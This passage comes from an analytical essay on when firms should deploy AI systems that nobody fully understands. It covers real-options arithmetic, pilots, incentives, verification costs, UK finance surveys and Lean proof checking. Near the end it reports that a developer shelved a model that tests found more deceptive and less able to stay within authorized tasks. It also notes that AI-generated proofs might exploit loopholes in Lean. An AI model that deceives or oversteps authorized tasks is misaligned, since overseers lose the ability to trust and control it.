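The company probably knows s and k fairly well, but it has to guess q. It can work backward instead and ask how likely a flaw would have to be to justify waiting. The break-even probability is

q = (s + k)/(d × L + s)

With a perfect study, the threshold probability is 11/160, or about 6.9%. With d = 0.5, it is about 12.9%. If the possible loss were $300 million instead of $150 million, the threshold for a perfect study would be about 3.5%. At the 6.9% threshold, a manager who puts the chance of a flaw at 5% and one who puts it at 10% will disagree about what to do, and there may be no data to show which of them is right.

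When q is above 25%, deploying the system without a study would lose money on average, so the alternative to studying it is to reject it. At q = 0.3, for example, a perfect study makes the project worth $27 million, while deploying at once would lose $10 million. A company this unsure of a system loses nothing by delaying it, apart from the cost of the study.

The assumption that the study never rejects a sound system is generous, because researchers who look for faults in a network will find odd behavior, some of it harmless. Each sound system that the company wrongly drops costs it four years of savings. Dropping about 14% of sound systems would erase the $5 million advantage of even an otherwise perfect study. This is a practical reason to test an explanation method before relying on it, as Méloux and colleagues recommend.

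The example also shows that "option value" can mean two things. Arrow and Fisher's measure, used by environmental economists, and Dixit and Pindyck's come from the same comparison but can give different amounts, although Fisher argued that they are equivalent. With a perfect study, Arrow and Fisher's measure would be $15 million before the study's fee, since it counts only the gain from learning. Dixit and Pindyck's would be $5 million, because it compares waiting with the best choice the company could make today and so deducts the savings lost in the meantime. Fisher's algebra cancels the value of investing at once, which is correct only when investing at once is no better than waiting without learning anything, and here it is $9 million better. Managers who hear that an option is worth $15 million should therefore ask whether that figure subtracts the cost of delay.

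### Using a pilot to find the flaw

Instead of studying the system on paper, the company could run a one-year pilot at a tenth of full scale. It would earn a tenth of the annual savings, or $1 million, and pay nothing for a study. If the flaw appears during the pilot, the company loses a tenth of L, or $15 million, and stops. If the flaw exists but does not appear during the pilot, the company deploys fully and loses the whole $150 million.

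A sound system yields 1 + 40 = $41 million. If the pilot always reveals a flaw, its expected value is 0.9 × 41 − 0.1 × 15 = $35.4 million, slightly better than a perfect study. If it reveals the flaw 80% of the time, the expected loss rises from $1.5 million to $4.2 million, and the pilot is worth $32.7 million, which is still better than deploying at once. When a pilot and a study are equally likely to find the flaw, the pilot is worth slightly more because it earns something and has no fee.

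But they are often not equally likely to find it. Suppose the system would handle 100,000 cases a year at full scale, and the flaw shows itself on average once in 50,000 cases. The pilot covers 10,000 cases, so the chance that the flaw appears even once is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000

or about 18%. Over four years of full use, the company would run into it about eight times. A pilot this unlikely to reveal the flaw is worth only $24.3 million, about $6 million less than deploying at once. The company has given up most of a year's savings for a test that usually finds nothing.

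| Choice | Chance of finding a flaw | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | none beforehand | $30.0 million |
| Shelve the system for a year without studying it | 0% | $21.0 million |
| Study it for a year | 100% | $35.0 million |
| Study it for a year | 50% | $27.5 million |
| Pilot | 100% | $35.4 million |
| Pilot | 80% | $32.7 million |
| Pilot | 18% | $24.3 million |

Pilots are therefore poor at detecting rare failures. A larger pilot helps, but it would need about 175,000 cases, or nearly two years of full use, to have a 97% chance of revealing this flaw. By then the company would have suffered much of the loss it was trying to avoid. Pilots are better suited to systems whose failures are frequent and inexpensive, such as one that answers customers' letters. When failures are rare and expensive, a successful pilot may do harm if it persuades managers that they have tested for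 them.

Some failures occur only under certain conditions, so even a large pilot may miss them. If the lender's network relies on borrowers being able to refinance, a pilot in a year of low interest rates will go well whether the lender makes a thousand loans or a million. A study of the network's inner workings could reveal the danger before rates rise. The table does not include this advantage, which depends on whether researchers can carry out such a study.

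### Why faster progress can be a reason to wait

The calculation so far assumes that the system stays the same while the company decides. But AI systems are improving quickly, which gives companies another reason to wait, since a system installed today may soon look poor beside newer ones. *Real Options and IT Platform Adoption*, a much earlier paper on information technology, examined the similar problem of when a firm should be among the first to adopt a new technology. It combined twelve factors that affect the value of adopting early, drawing on work on strategy, learning, fashion and adaptation.

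Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, published a model of this choice in September. A company can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. A year later it sees how good AI has become, and if it has not yet deployed, it decides whether to do so. Its yearly surplus from using AI is A × c × m, where A is the importance of the task, c is the company's skill in using AI and m is the quality of the best AI on the market. With some letters changed from Tewari's, the values of the three choices are:

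Deploy = Acm − I + bA(c + g)[m + ρ(E[M] − m)]

Wait = b × E[max(AcM − I, 0)]

Pilot = −p + b × E[max(A(c + h)M − I, 0)]

Here I is the cost of full deployment, which the company cannot recover, and M is the quality of AI next year, which nobody knows yet. The factor b discounts next year's money. Deploying adds g to the company's skill, while a pilot costs p and adds h. The most important symbol is ρ, the share of next year's improvement that a system installed today can absorb without being rebuilt. It is near 1 for a company that can swap in a new model by changing one setting, and near 0 for a company that has built its software, data and procedures around the quirks of one model.

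The "max" in the second and third formulas means that the company deploys next year only if doing so is profitable. It can benefit from good outcomes and avoid bad ones, so greater uncertainty about M raises the value of waiting and of a pilot. The value of deploying now depends only on the average of M, because the company has to accept bad outcomes as well as good ones.

Tewari calculates some values with made-up but convenient numbers. Today's quality is m = 1, deployment costs 2, the company's skill is 0.8, and a pilot costs 0.12 and raises that skill to 1.2. The first two rows below use the progress Tewari assumes, and the third applies the same formulas to still faster progress:

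| Average quality of AI next year | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, ρ = 20% | Deploy, ρ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 3.0 | 0.47 | 1.40 | 0.13 | 1.27 |

A company with an inflexible system (ρ = 20%) should run a pilot in every row. One with a flexible system (ρ = 80%) should deploy now if it expects quality to reach 1.8 or 2.4, but should run a pilot if it expects 3.0. Faster progress makes AI more valuable and still delays full deployment. The company that waits will get the whole improvement if it deploys next year, while the one that deploys now gets only part of it. In Tewari's model, an increase in expected progress favors waiting over deploying when

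c × (the probability that deploying next year will pay) > ρ × (c + g)

The minimum ρ at which a company should deploy also rises, from about 48% in the first row to 73% in the second and 87% in the third. Tewari notes that it does not always rise with progress. When progress is modest, a little more can help the flexible system more than it helps the pilot.

Under this model, a pilot is better than waiting only if it increases the expected profit from next year's decision by more than the pilot costs. An impressive demonstration fails this test if it teaches the company nothing it can use with another AI model. What the company learns about which data it can legally use, how to measure errors, or which cases need a person will still be useful after the AI model changes.

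However, Tewari's model is about organizational learning, not explaining AI systems. The company in it gets better at using AI, and could do so without ever learning why an AI system makes its decisions. The model leaves out hidden flaws in the AI, so a pilot can never lose more than its cost, and it assumes the company knows in advance exactly how much it will learn. Flexibility is free, and rivals appear only as a fixed cost of delay. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specializes in AI and business software, and discloses possibly holding investments that the paper's themes could affect. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has yet tested the predictions against company records.

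The two calculations can still be roughly combined. If a company expects to replace its network within a year, a study that explains only that network will soon be worth little, because the replacement may not have the flaw the study finds and may have a new one. In the earlier example, a system that lasted two years instead of five would also have fewer years of savings left after a delay. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for learning how to test and examine models in general, and weakens the case for holding back a particular model until someone has explained it.

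### When a staged decision is not an option

All these calculations assume that the company stops when it gets bad news. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that this is often false, and that splitting an investment into stages does not by itself create an option. The holder of a share option can only wait and see. The holder cannot affect the share price, which is public, and the option expires on a known date. A company with a new technology can "act and see" by changing the product, trying another market or spending more, so it can always find a reason to continue.

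Adner and Levinthal compare this to the philosopher Karl Popper's point that no experiment can prove a theory true. A company faces the reverse problem, because it can prove that a project works by making it work but cannot prove that it will never work. If a coding agent produces bad payment software during a pilot, its supporters can suggest a newer model, clearer instructions or a less demanding task. Each suggestion may be sensible, but together they can keep the pilot going indefinitely.

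Executives and project managers also have different incentives. An executive who oversees twenty pilots can easily lose one, but the manager of that pilot may lose a promotion. Adner and Levinthal call this the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers they spoke to at high-technology firms said projects were hard to shut down. One firm had a "death row" list of projects that it had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

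In the worked example, if the pilot always reveals the flaw but the company stops only half the time and otherwise talks itself into full deployment, the pilot's value falls from $35.4 million to about $28.7 million. That is less than the $30 million from deploying at once. The chance of stopping a flawed system is the chance of finding the flaw multiplied by the chance of acting on it. A pilot that reveals 80% of flaws in a company that acts on 75% of them therefore stops only 60% of flawed systems, and is worth the same as deploying at once.

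Studying a network raises a similar difficulty. Researchers who find no flaw cannot show that there is none, and they can always ask for six more months. If they do, the company forgoes more savings without deciding anything. Adner and Levinthal propose setting milestones, strict deadlines and limits on a project's scope before it starts. In the example, the company could decide in advance to end the study after a year and to drop the system only if researchers had found a fault they could reproduce.

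Under such rules, a company may shut down a pilot that has failed at its original task but would have revealed a better use for the system. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal objected that several scholars who replied to the article had treated the difficulty of stopping as only a problem of implementation. In their view, a company has to choose between efficient abandonment and open-ended discovery. For a system that might cause a large loss, though, the choice seems fairly easy. The company can stop the pilot under the rule it set and propose the new use as a separate project, with its own limit on losses.

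Adner and Levinthal also warn that the inputs to an option calculation are hard to estimate for strategic projects, and that assuming a longer life for an option makes it look more valuable. An enthusiastic manager can use this to justify almost any pilot, and a cautious manager can justify almost any delay by assuming a high enough q. One check is whether the company has abandoned projects before. Adner and Levinthal expect firms that really manage their projects as options to abandon more of them, and sooner. If a company has run thirty AI pilots and never stopped one because of what it learned, it should not count the ability to stop among the benefits of the next.

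### The danger of keeping the old system

The calculation so far assumes that the old system is safe, so a company that waits loses only the $10 million of savings. David Mussington, a former official of the US government's cybersecurity agency, disputes this assumption in *The Deferral Trap*, a white paper that the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology released in April 2026. He accepts that AI systems can be opaque and dangerous, but argues that organizations defending computer networks face attackers who are adopting AI, so their old defenses become weaker every month.

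SC Media's *The deferral trap*, an article summarizing the paper, describes how the problems caused by delay can compound. Attackers get further ahead, and other organizations write the standards. The organization's staff gain no experience in judging what AI systems produce, so they cannot supervise such systems well when they arrive. Waiting in order to adopt AI responsibly can therefore leave an organization less able to do so.

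The first of these points fits easily into the worked example. Let w be the additional damage the company can expect from keeping the old system for another year, if s does not already include it. Waiting then wins only when

d × q × L > (1 − q) × s + k + w

With a perfect study, waiting had a $5 million advantage, so the company should deploy now if w is larger than that. Experience matters for d because staff who have never used such a system may be worse at finding its flaws. If so, a year of study without any use will achieve less than the company hopes. A small pilot would help, as it does in Tewari's model.

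The evidence for a large w is weaker than the evidence that attacks are getting worse. SC Media cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation linked to China that gained access to American infrastructure networks in preparation for possible sabotage, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities by itself. These examples show that defenders face a growing danger, but not how many attacks an AI defense would have stopped, which is what w measures. An attacker may also deliberately look for the hidden flaw in a defensive AI system, which would increase both q and L. The argument also depends on having an adversary, and a lender's scorecard does not become dangerous just because the lender keeps it for another year, although rivals with better models may take its best customers.

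Mussington proposes "governed adoption", in which a person has to exercise judgment before anyone acts on an important output, staff can trace each claim to its source, and the organization keeps independent records of what the system did. These safeguards would mainly reduce L, the loss if the system turns out to be flawed. In the worked example, a company that could cut the possible loss from $150 million to below $100 million, without losing any of the savings, would do better to deploy now than to wait a year for even a perfect study. If the checks took enough staff time to halve the savings, the break-even loss would fall to $55 million, because a year's delay would then cost the company much less.

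## Why do organizations deploy before they understand?

The waiting rule in the last section assumed that the company pays for all the damage a flawed system does. Usually other people pay for some of it. If the lender's network rejects good applicants, they may lose a house or a business, while the lender loses only the profit on their loans. Let b be the share of the loss that falls on the company (it has nothing to do with the discount factor in Tewari's model). The company then waits only if

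b × d × q × L > (1 − q) × s + k

In the worked example, a year's study that is certain to find any hidden flaw prevents an expected loss of $15 million, and waiting for it costs $10 million. A company that bears only half the loss would avoid $7.5 million in expected losses by waiting, which is less than the $10 million cost, so it deploys without the study.

| Choice | Company | Everyone else | Together |
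|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | $37.5 million | −$7.5 million | $30 million |
| Wait for a perfect study | $35 million | $0 | $35 million |

The company gains $2.5 million by deploying early, while everyone else loses $7.5 million. It would wait only if it bore more than two thirds of the loss. Liability law, insurance and the size of the company all strongly affect that share. A company with assets of $60 million cannot pay more than 40% of a $150 million loss, even if a court orders it to.

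A small b also makes a company tolerate worse systems. At b = 0.5, the chance of a flaw has to reach 12.9% before the company will wait for a perfect study, compared with 6.9% if it bore the whole loss. If no useful study exists and the chance of a flaw is 30%, deploying causes an average net loss of $10 million for everyone combined, but the company still expects to make $12.5 million.

Other people may also share the gains. Suppose the system lets the company cut its prices, which saves customers another $10 million a year. A year's delay then costs $19 million, including the study, while even a perfect study prevents only $15 million in losses. Deploying now is best for everyone taken together, though it may still hurt some people. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile overall once customers gain more than about $5.6 million a year. A low b is therefore a reason to suspect that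 a company is deploying too early, but not proof.

### When a rival might move first

A company that waits may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two companies face the choice in the worked example, each bears its own losses in full, and a company that deploys a year before the other takes $8 million of profit from it. These are the first company's expected profits if the study is perfect:

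| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $35 million | $27 million |
| Company deploys now | $38 million | $30 million |

The company makes $3 million more by deploying now, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both deploy and make $30 million each, when they could have made $35 million each by waiting. This happens whenever the first to deploy can take more from the other than the $5 million each would gain if both waited. The $8 million that one company loses goes to its rival, so it gives the two of them together no reason to hurry.

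*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) studied this kind of race for investments in general and found that competition destroys most of the value of waiting. A firm with no rivals may wait until a project is worth far more than it costs, while firms competing to build the same kind of capacity invest when it is worth barely more than its cost.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) shows that rivals can wait longer than a single firm would. In the model, two firms can each start research toward a patent that only one can win. Depending on the model's parameters, either one firm rushes in and the other follows later, or both hold back because each knows that if it starts, the other will start at once and both will be in an expensive race.

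The value of deploying first depends largely on how long the lead lasts. If a rival can deploy a similar system a month later, the first company gains perhaps a twelfth of what a year's lead would bring, which is too little to justify the risk. Competition removes most of the value of waiting when customers rarely switch back, or when the leader collects data that followers cannot get. Competition matters much less when a system only reduces a company's internal costs and doesn't change its prices.

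The early company can also lose customers to its rival if its system fails. Suppose it takes $8 million of business from the rival if the system is sound but loses $40 million to the rival if the system fails. Its expected gain from going first falls to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40 = $3.2 million, which is below $5 million, so both companies wait. This result holds only if customers hear about the failure and the rival's system doesn't have the same flaw. Two lenders that rent the same model would probably fail together, so neither would expect to lose business to the other.

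Grenadier and Weeds studied uncertainty that clears up as time passes, whereas someone has to look for a hidden flaw. If one company studies its system and publishes what it finds, its rivals learn about similar systems without giving up any savings, so each company has another reason to leave the study to others.

### When producing is cheaper than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce much faster than it is making work cheap to check. Two costs determine what happens to each task. In words, their formulas are

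cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage of a person who could do it. They verify the result when verification costs less than the most they are willing to spend on it.

Tasks differ most in how long their errors take to appear. A programmer learns of some mistakes within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, while an investor in a new company may have to wait years. The formula counts the whole wait as a cost, even if the expert spends only an hour on the review, because somebody has to be responsible for the result until the outcome is known. A loan that takes a year to go bad is therefore expensive to verify. Understanding can reduce this cost by letting staff foresee some defaults.

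Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are cheap to verify. Catalini and colleagues are most worried about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "runaway risk zone". More computing power moves tasks into this zone by making them cheaper to automate, but it doesn't increase the number of experienced people who can check them.

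Catalini and colleagues measure the gap between production and checking by subtracting the share of tasks that people can affordably verify from the share that AI can affordably do. This can mislead, as they acknowledge. Suppose AI can affordably do 50% of tasks and people can affordably verify 60%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is minus ten percentage points, which looks safe, yet firms can automate 20% of all tasks without being able to check them affordably. The better figure to watch is this share of tasks that AI can affordably do but people can't affordably verify.

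Unchecked work can grow faster than production. In the model, the harm is proportional to

(share of work that misses its purpose) × (share unverified) × (volume of work)

Suppose AI does 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the work misses its purpose, and people check 600 of the tasks. Then 40 bad results get through. If AI then does 3,000 tasks and people still check only 600, the number of bad results that get through rises sixfold to 240, while production has only tripled.

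Organizations may also become less able to check AI outputs. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the experts it will need later. In the simplest version of the model, if AI does half of the routine work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of verifying work doubles. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with firms automating junior jobs, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking AI outputs.

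Firms could also use AI for the checking, which would cut the measured cost. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will approve the same mistakes, so a firm may record more verified work while its results get worse.

Deploying unverified work becomes rational for a firm because it keeps the savings and bears only part of the harm. How much it will spend on verification depends on the share of the harm it bears, its "skin in the game" (b). In the worked example, finding the flaw for certain prevents an expected loss of $15 million, but a company with b = 0.5 would spend no more than $7.5 million to find it. The company will therefore skip a check that costs between $7.5 million and $15 million, even though the check would prevent more harm than it costs. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for MIT's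 business school, Murray adds that competitive pressure pushes some companies to deploy before people have fully checked their systems. Catalini told Murray that this is "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

All of this is theory. Catalini and colleagues prove that their conclusions follow from their assumptions, but they do not estimate the model from data. The full version makes the severe assumption that unverified AI work adds nothing useful to the economy, when a result that nobody checked may still be good. In the worked example, nine out of ten systems are sound and would save the company money whether or not anyone studied them.

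The theory predicts that firms check least where errors appear late, and that they check more once the law makes them pay for more of the harm. To test the theory, researchers would need records for each task of what the AI system cost to run, how long people spent checking, how experienced those people were, how long errors took to appear and what the errors cost. They would also need to know how often unchecked work was wrong, so they could tell a firm that had given up on checking from one that had stopped because its AI system rarely made mistakes.

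Such records will be hard to find. Catalini and colleagues cite work by Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI. His work shows that firms' performance measures rarely capture the effort of checking and that some employees hide their AI use from their managers.

### How an employee decides whether to check

Even a company that bears the whole loss depends on employees who don't. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of one worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the answer, or give it to the system and accept whatever comes back. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. The chance of a correct result is

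(1 − x) × p + x × [a + (1 − a) × f × p]

where x is the share of tasks the worker delegates, p is the chance that the worker gets a task right, a is the chance that the AI system does, and f is the chance that checking catches an AI error. The worker weighs success against effort. The institution does too, but it cares more about success and less about the worker's effort.

The values that Huang and colleagues chose as an illustration show how the two can disagree. The worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI system 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. A worker who spends effort e on checking (between 0 and 1) catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe) of the system's errors, where α is the worker's ability to check. Four workers who differ only in α and in how much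 effort the task takes by hand would do the following, with gains measured against doing everything by hand:

| Effort by hand | Checking ability α | What the worker does | Correct results | Worker's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.10 | Does the task | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | Accepts AI answers unchecked | 65% | 0.10 | −2.15 |
| 1.3 | 0.23 | Delegates and checks a little | 70% | about 0 | −1.16 |
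| 1.5 | 1.00 | Delegates and checks well | 81% | 1.24 | 1.63 |

The first two workers are almost identical. If either delegates without checking, the expected value of their success falls by 1.4, because the AI system is right ten percentage points less often than they are and success is worth 14. The first worker would save only 1.3 in effort and keeps doing the task, while the second would save 1.5 and stops doing it. Nobody delegates half of the tasks, because if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is. So a small difference between people, or a slightly harder task, can turn someone who does careful work into someone who approves everything.

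Training can backfire for the same reason. A worker with α = 0.22 who needs 1.3 of effort to do the task by hand would still do it that way. If training raises α to 0.23, the same worker starts delegating and checks just enough to make delegating worthwhile, and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 70%. The institution benefits only if training raises α much further. Improving the AI system can backfire too. If its accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, the first worker in the table would also start accepting its answers unchecked, and that worker's results would get worse.

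Among workers who already delegate, checking declines more smoothly as α falls. A worker who needs 1.5 of effort by hand would put 0.62 into checking at α = 0.3, 0.31 at α = 0.2, and nothing below about 0.16. If starting a check takes a fixed amount of effort, such as an hour spent collecting the records, the final drop to zero is also sudden. Huang and colleagues found that checking becomes less smooth when they relax their assumptions about the effort it takes and its results. When they add a penalty that rises steeply with the share of tasks delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the sudden switch disappears.

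Opacity probably makes the problem worse, though the delegation model doesn't include it. A loan officer who sees only a score has little to check it against, so their α is low however capable they are. In the delegation model, failing to override the AI system is a mistake because the system is less accurate than the worker. In the stocking experiment by DeStefano and colleagues, however, the opaque model gave better advice, and employees did well not to override it.

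Huang and colleagues used records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI to show how the model's parameters could be estimated from data. One clinician read 38 cases, and a reading counted as correct only if it agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with AI, but took about two thirds as long with AI. The AI system alone got 14 right. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors. Huang and colleagues say that this does not validate the model, and a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

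An institution that can see the problem can often fix it cheaply. The second worker in the table gains 0.10 by accepting unchecked answers, which costs the institution 2.15. A bonus of slightly more than 1 for each correct result would make that worker do the task by hand again, and would cost the institution about 0.75 per task. Huang and colleagues also consider paying for the checking itself, which helps only if managers can observe the checking.

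### Why managers get little credit for waiting

Managers face a similar problem with whole systems. The lender's accounts show what the network saved this quarter, but not the losses that studying it prevented.

Suppose a manager persuades the company in the worked example to wait for a perfect study. Nine times out of ten, the study finds no flaw, and the company has spent $1 million and given up $10 million of savings to learn that it could have deployed a year earlier. One time in ten, the study finds a flaw, and the company drops a system that everyone had hoped would save $50 million. The manager has prevented a loss of $150 million, but colleagues may well say that the flaw would never have mattered. A manager who deploys at once looks good nine times out of ten, and in the tenth case the harm may not appear until someone else has the job.

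A manager who expects to change jobs bears even less of the loss. If the flaw is equally likely to appear in any of five years and the manager expects to leave after two, there is only a 40% chance that it will appear before the manager leaves. In a company that bears half of any loss, the manager therefore decides as if b were 0.2. The chance of a flaw would have to exceed 27.5% before even a perfect study seemed worth the wait to the manager.

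A company can correct some of this by writing down, before the decision, how likely it thinks a flaw is and how much harm the flaw would do. It can then judge the manager on whether waiting was sensible at the time. It can also reward staff for reporting faults that others can reproduce, so that a prevented failure leaves some record, though this might encourage people to report harmless oddities.

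### Buying a system that nobody can inspect

Vendors usually keep an AI system's weights private, which makes the system riskier and may leave a buyer with no useful way to study it before deployment. In the worked example, if this reduces the chance of finding a flaw to 10%, a year of study costs $10 million and prevents only $1.5 million in expected losses. Under the waiting rule, the buyer should then either deploy immediately or refuse the system.

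The buyer could pay the vendor for access. If access made a perfect study possible, a buyer that bears the whole loss would pay up to $5 million for it, because waiting would be that much better than deploying now. A buyer that bears half the loss would pay nothing, because it would deploy now anyway. So vendors face little demand for disclosure, even when it would be worth a good deal to the public. Yet a vendor is well placed to study its own model. If fifty lenders rent the same model, one study before its release could serve them all, while fifty separate studies would cost fifty times as much and might all miss the same flaw.

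British financial firms offer some evidence of how common this is. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they fully understood them. The partial understanding was largely due to systems from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own. Suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and 64% of the uses in risk and compliance departments.

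Of the firms already using AI, 81% applied some explanation method, most often one that estimates how much each input matters. Many firms must therefore have had post-hoc explanations of models they did not feel they fully understood.

The regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. It drew 196 responses, 105 of them to the full set of questions. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), suppliers now provide 39% of the systems firms reported. Among the systems firms consider most important, the suppliers' share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%. Among respondents, 34% said limited transparency was a major constraint on using outside systems, and 40% named security and resilience.

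Firms are buying more of their most important AI systems from outside. Only 24% said they had a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Financial Times story. The 24% figure doesn't show that understanding has declined since 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI, including what it built itself. The regulators also caution that the two surveys had different respondents.

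Firms have adopted written AI policies faster than they have started checking their systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the survey had company-wide AI policies, standards or principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Monitoring costs money every month and usually finds nothing, whereas a policy is cheap to write and easy to show an inspector.

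### When companies hold back

The same firms are much more careful about letting AI act alone. Of those that completed the survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

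This caution about trades fits the rule that includes b. A bank that makes a bad trade loses its own money, often within minutes, so its share of the loss is close to 1 and the manager responsible is still in the job when the loss occurs. The survey can't establish that this is why firms are cautious, since regulation and the unreliability of agents would also make them careful.

Reputation can make a company wait even if it would pay for only part of the direct damage. Suppose that a failure would also cost the company F in future profits, because customers no longer trusted it. With a perfect study, the company waits if

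q × (b × L + F) > (1 − q) × s + k

At b = 0.5, this holds when F is more than $25 million. A well-known bank could easily lose that much business after a public scandal. A supplier that customers have never heard of might lose very little, and so might a lender whose rejected applicants never learn that their rejections came from a flawed network.

AI developers sometimes hold back too. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. A developer that sells to the public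 has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI gave up the income from a finished model while its competitors kept selling theirs.

But OpenAI already knew about these faults. Failed tests can push the estimated chance of a serious flaw well past 25%, the point at which deploying without a study loses money in the worked example. Shelving a model with known faults is much easier than postponing one that has passed every test just because nobody can explain it. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, although nobody can fully explain how such models work.

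## Can checking an output replace understanding it?

A company that can't explain an AI output can still check whether it works. How well the check can replace an explanation depends mainly on whether anyone can write down everything the output has to do. Mathematicians can do this for a theorem, and engineers can do most of it for a radio chip, but programmers can rarely do it for business software.

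### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It breaks each proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them against the rules of logic. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in the tools that help people write proofs can't make a false theorem pass. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore rely on a proof without trusting or understanding whatever produced it.

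Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs by people trying to cheat, because either might exploit a loophole in Lean. For both, it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that states the theorem without proving it, and the AI system supplies its proof in a separate file. Comparator processes the proof file in an isolated part of the computer. It checks that the theorem in that file matches the original, including every definition used in the statement, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it runs several independently written kernels, the programs that check proofs, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

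On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each rule links two variables. Once someone chooses a value for one of the two, exactly one value of the other satisfies the rule. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly. The conjecture states that for any small ε and δ there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

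- puzzles in which some choice satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules, from
- puzzles in which no choice satisfies more than a share δ.

"NP-hard" means that no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. For example, with ε and δ both at 1%, a computer can't quickly tell a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is barely solvable. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem as extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

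The proof comes with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that, the day after the release, almost all of the 372 results OpenAI had published with it had apparently yet to be understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward proving the conjecture, texted him that the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one of the paper's main components was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. The proof uses a strange recursive code unlike the ones specialists had tried, and Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof may exist.

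So people could be certain the theorem was true before they understood why, and for some purposes that is enough. Max Cut is the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A researcher looking for a fast method with a better guarantee than the best one known can now stop, because the theorem implies that none exists unless P = NP. Reading the proof would not change that decision. But a researcher who wants to prove the next theorem, or to find out which kinds of network are easier, needs the ideas in the proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises money for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

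Some of the results have no Lean certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026)). Somebody has to read these results before anyone can rely on them. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so producing such a paper now costs far less than having someone read it.

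### What people still have to check

Lean can check that a statement is proved, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Suppose a mathematician means to write Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "two odd numbers" by mistake. Lean would accept a short proof of this, since any such number is 1 plus an odd number, but the result would be of no interest.

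Checking the statement usually takes much less time than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a set of proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. A file in the release lists the twelve main statements in formal language, so someone checking the translation can read those instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions the statements use, because a familiar word may have an unusual definition.

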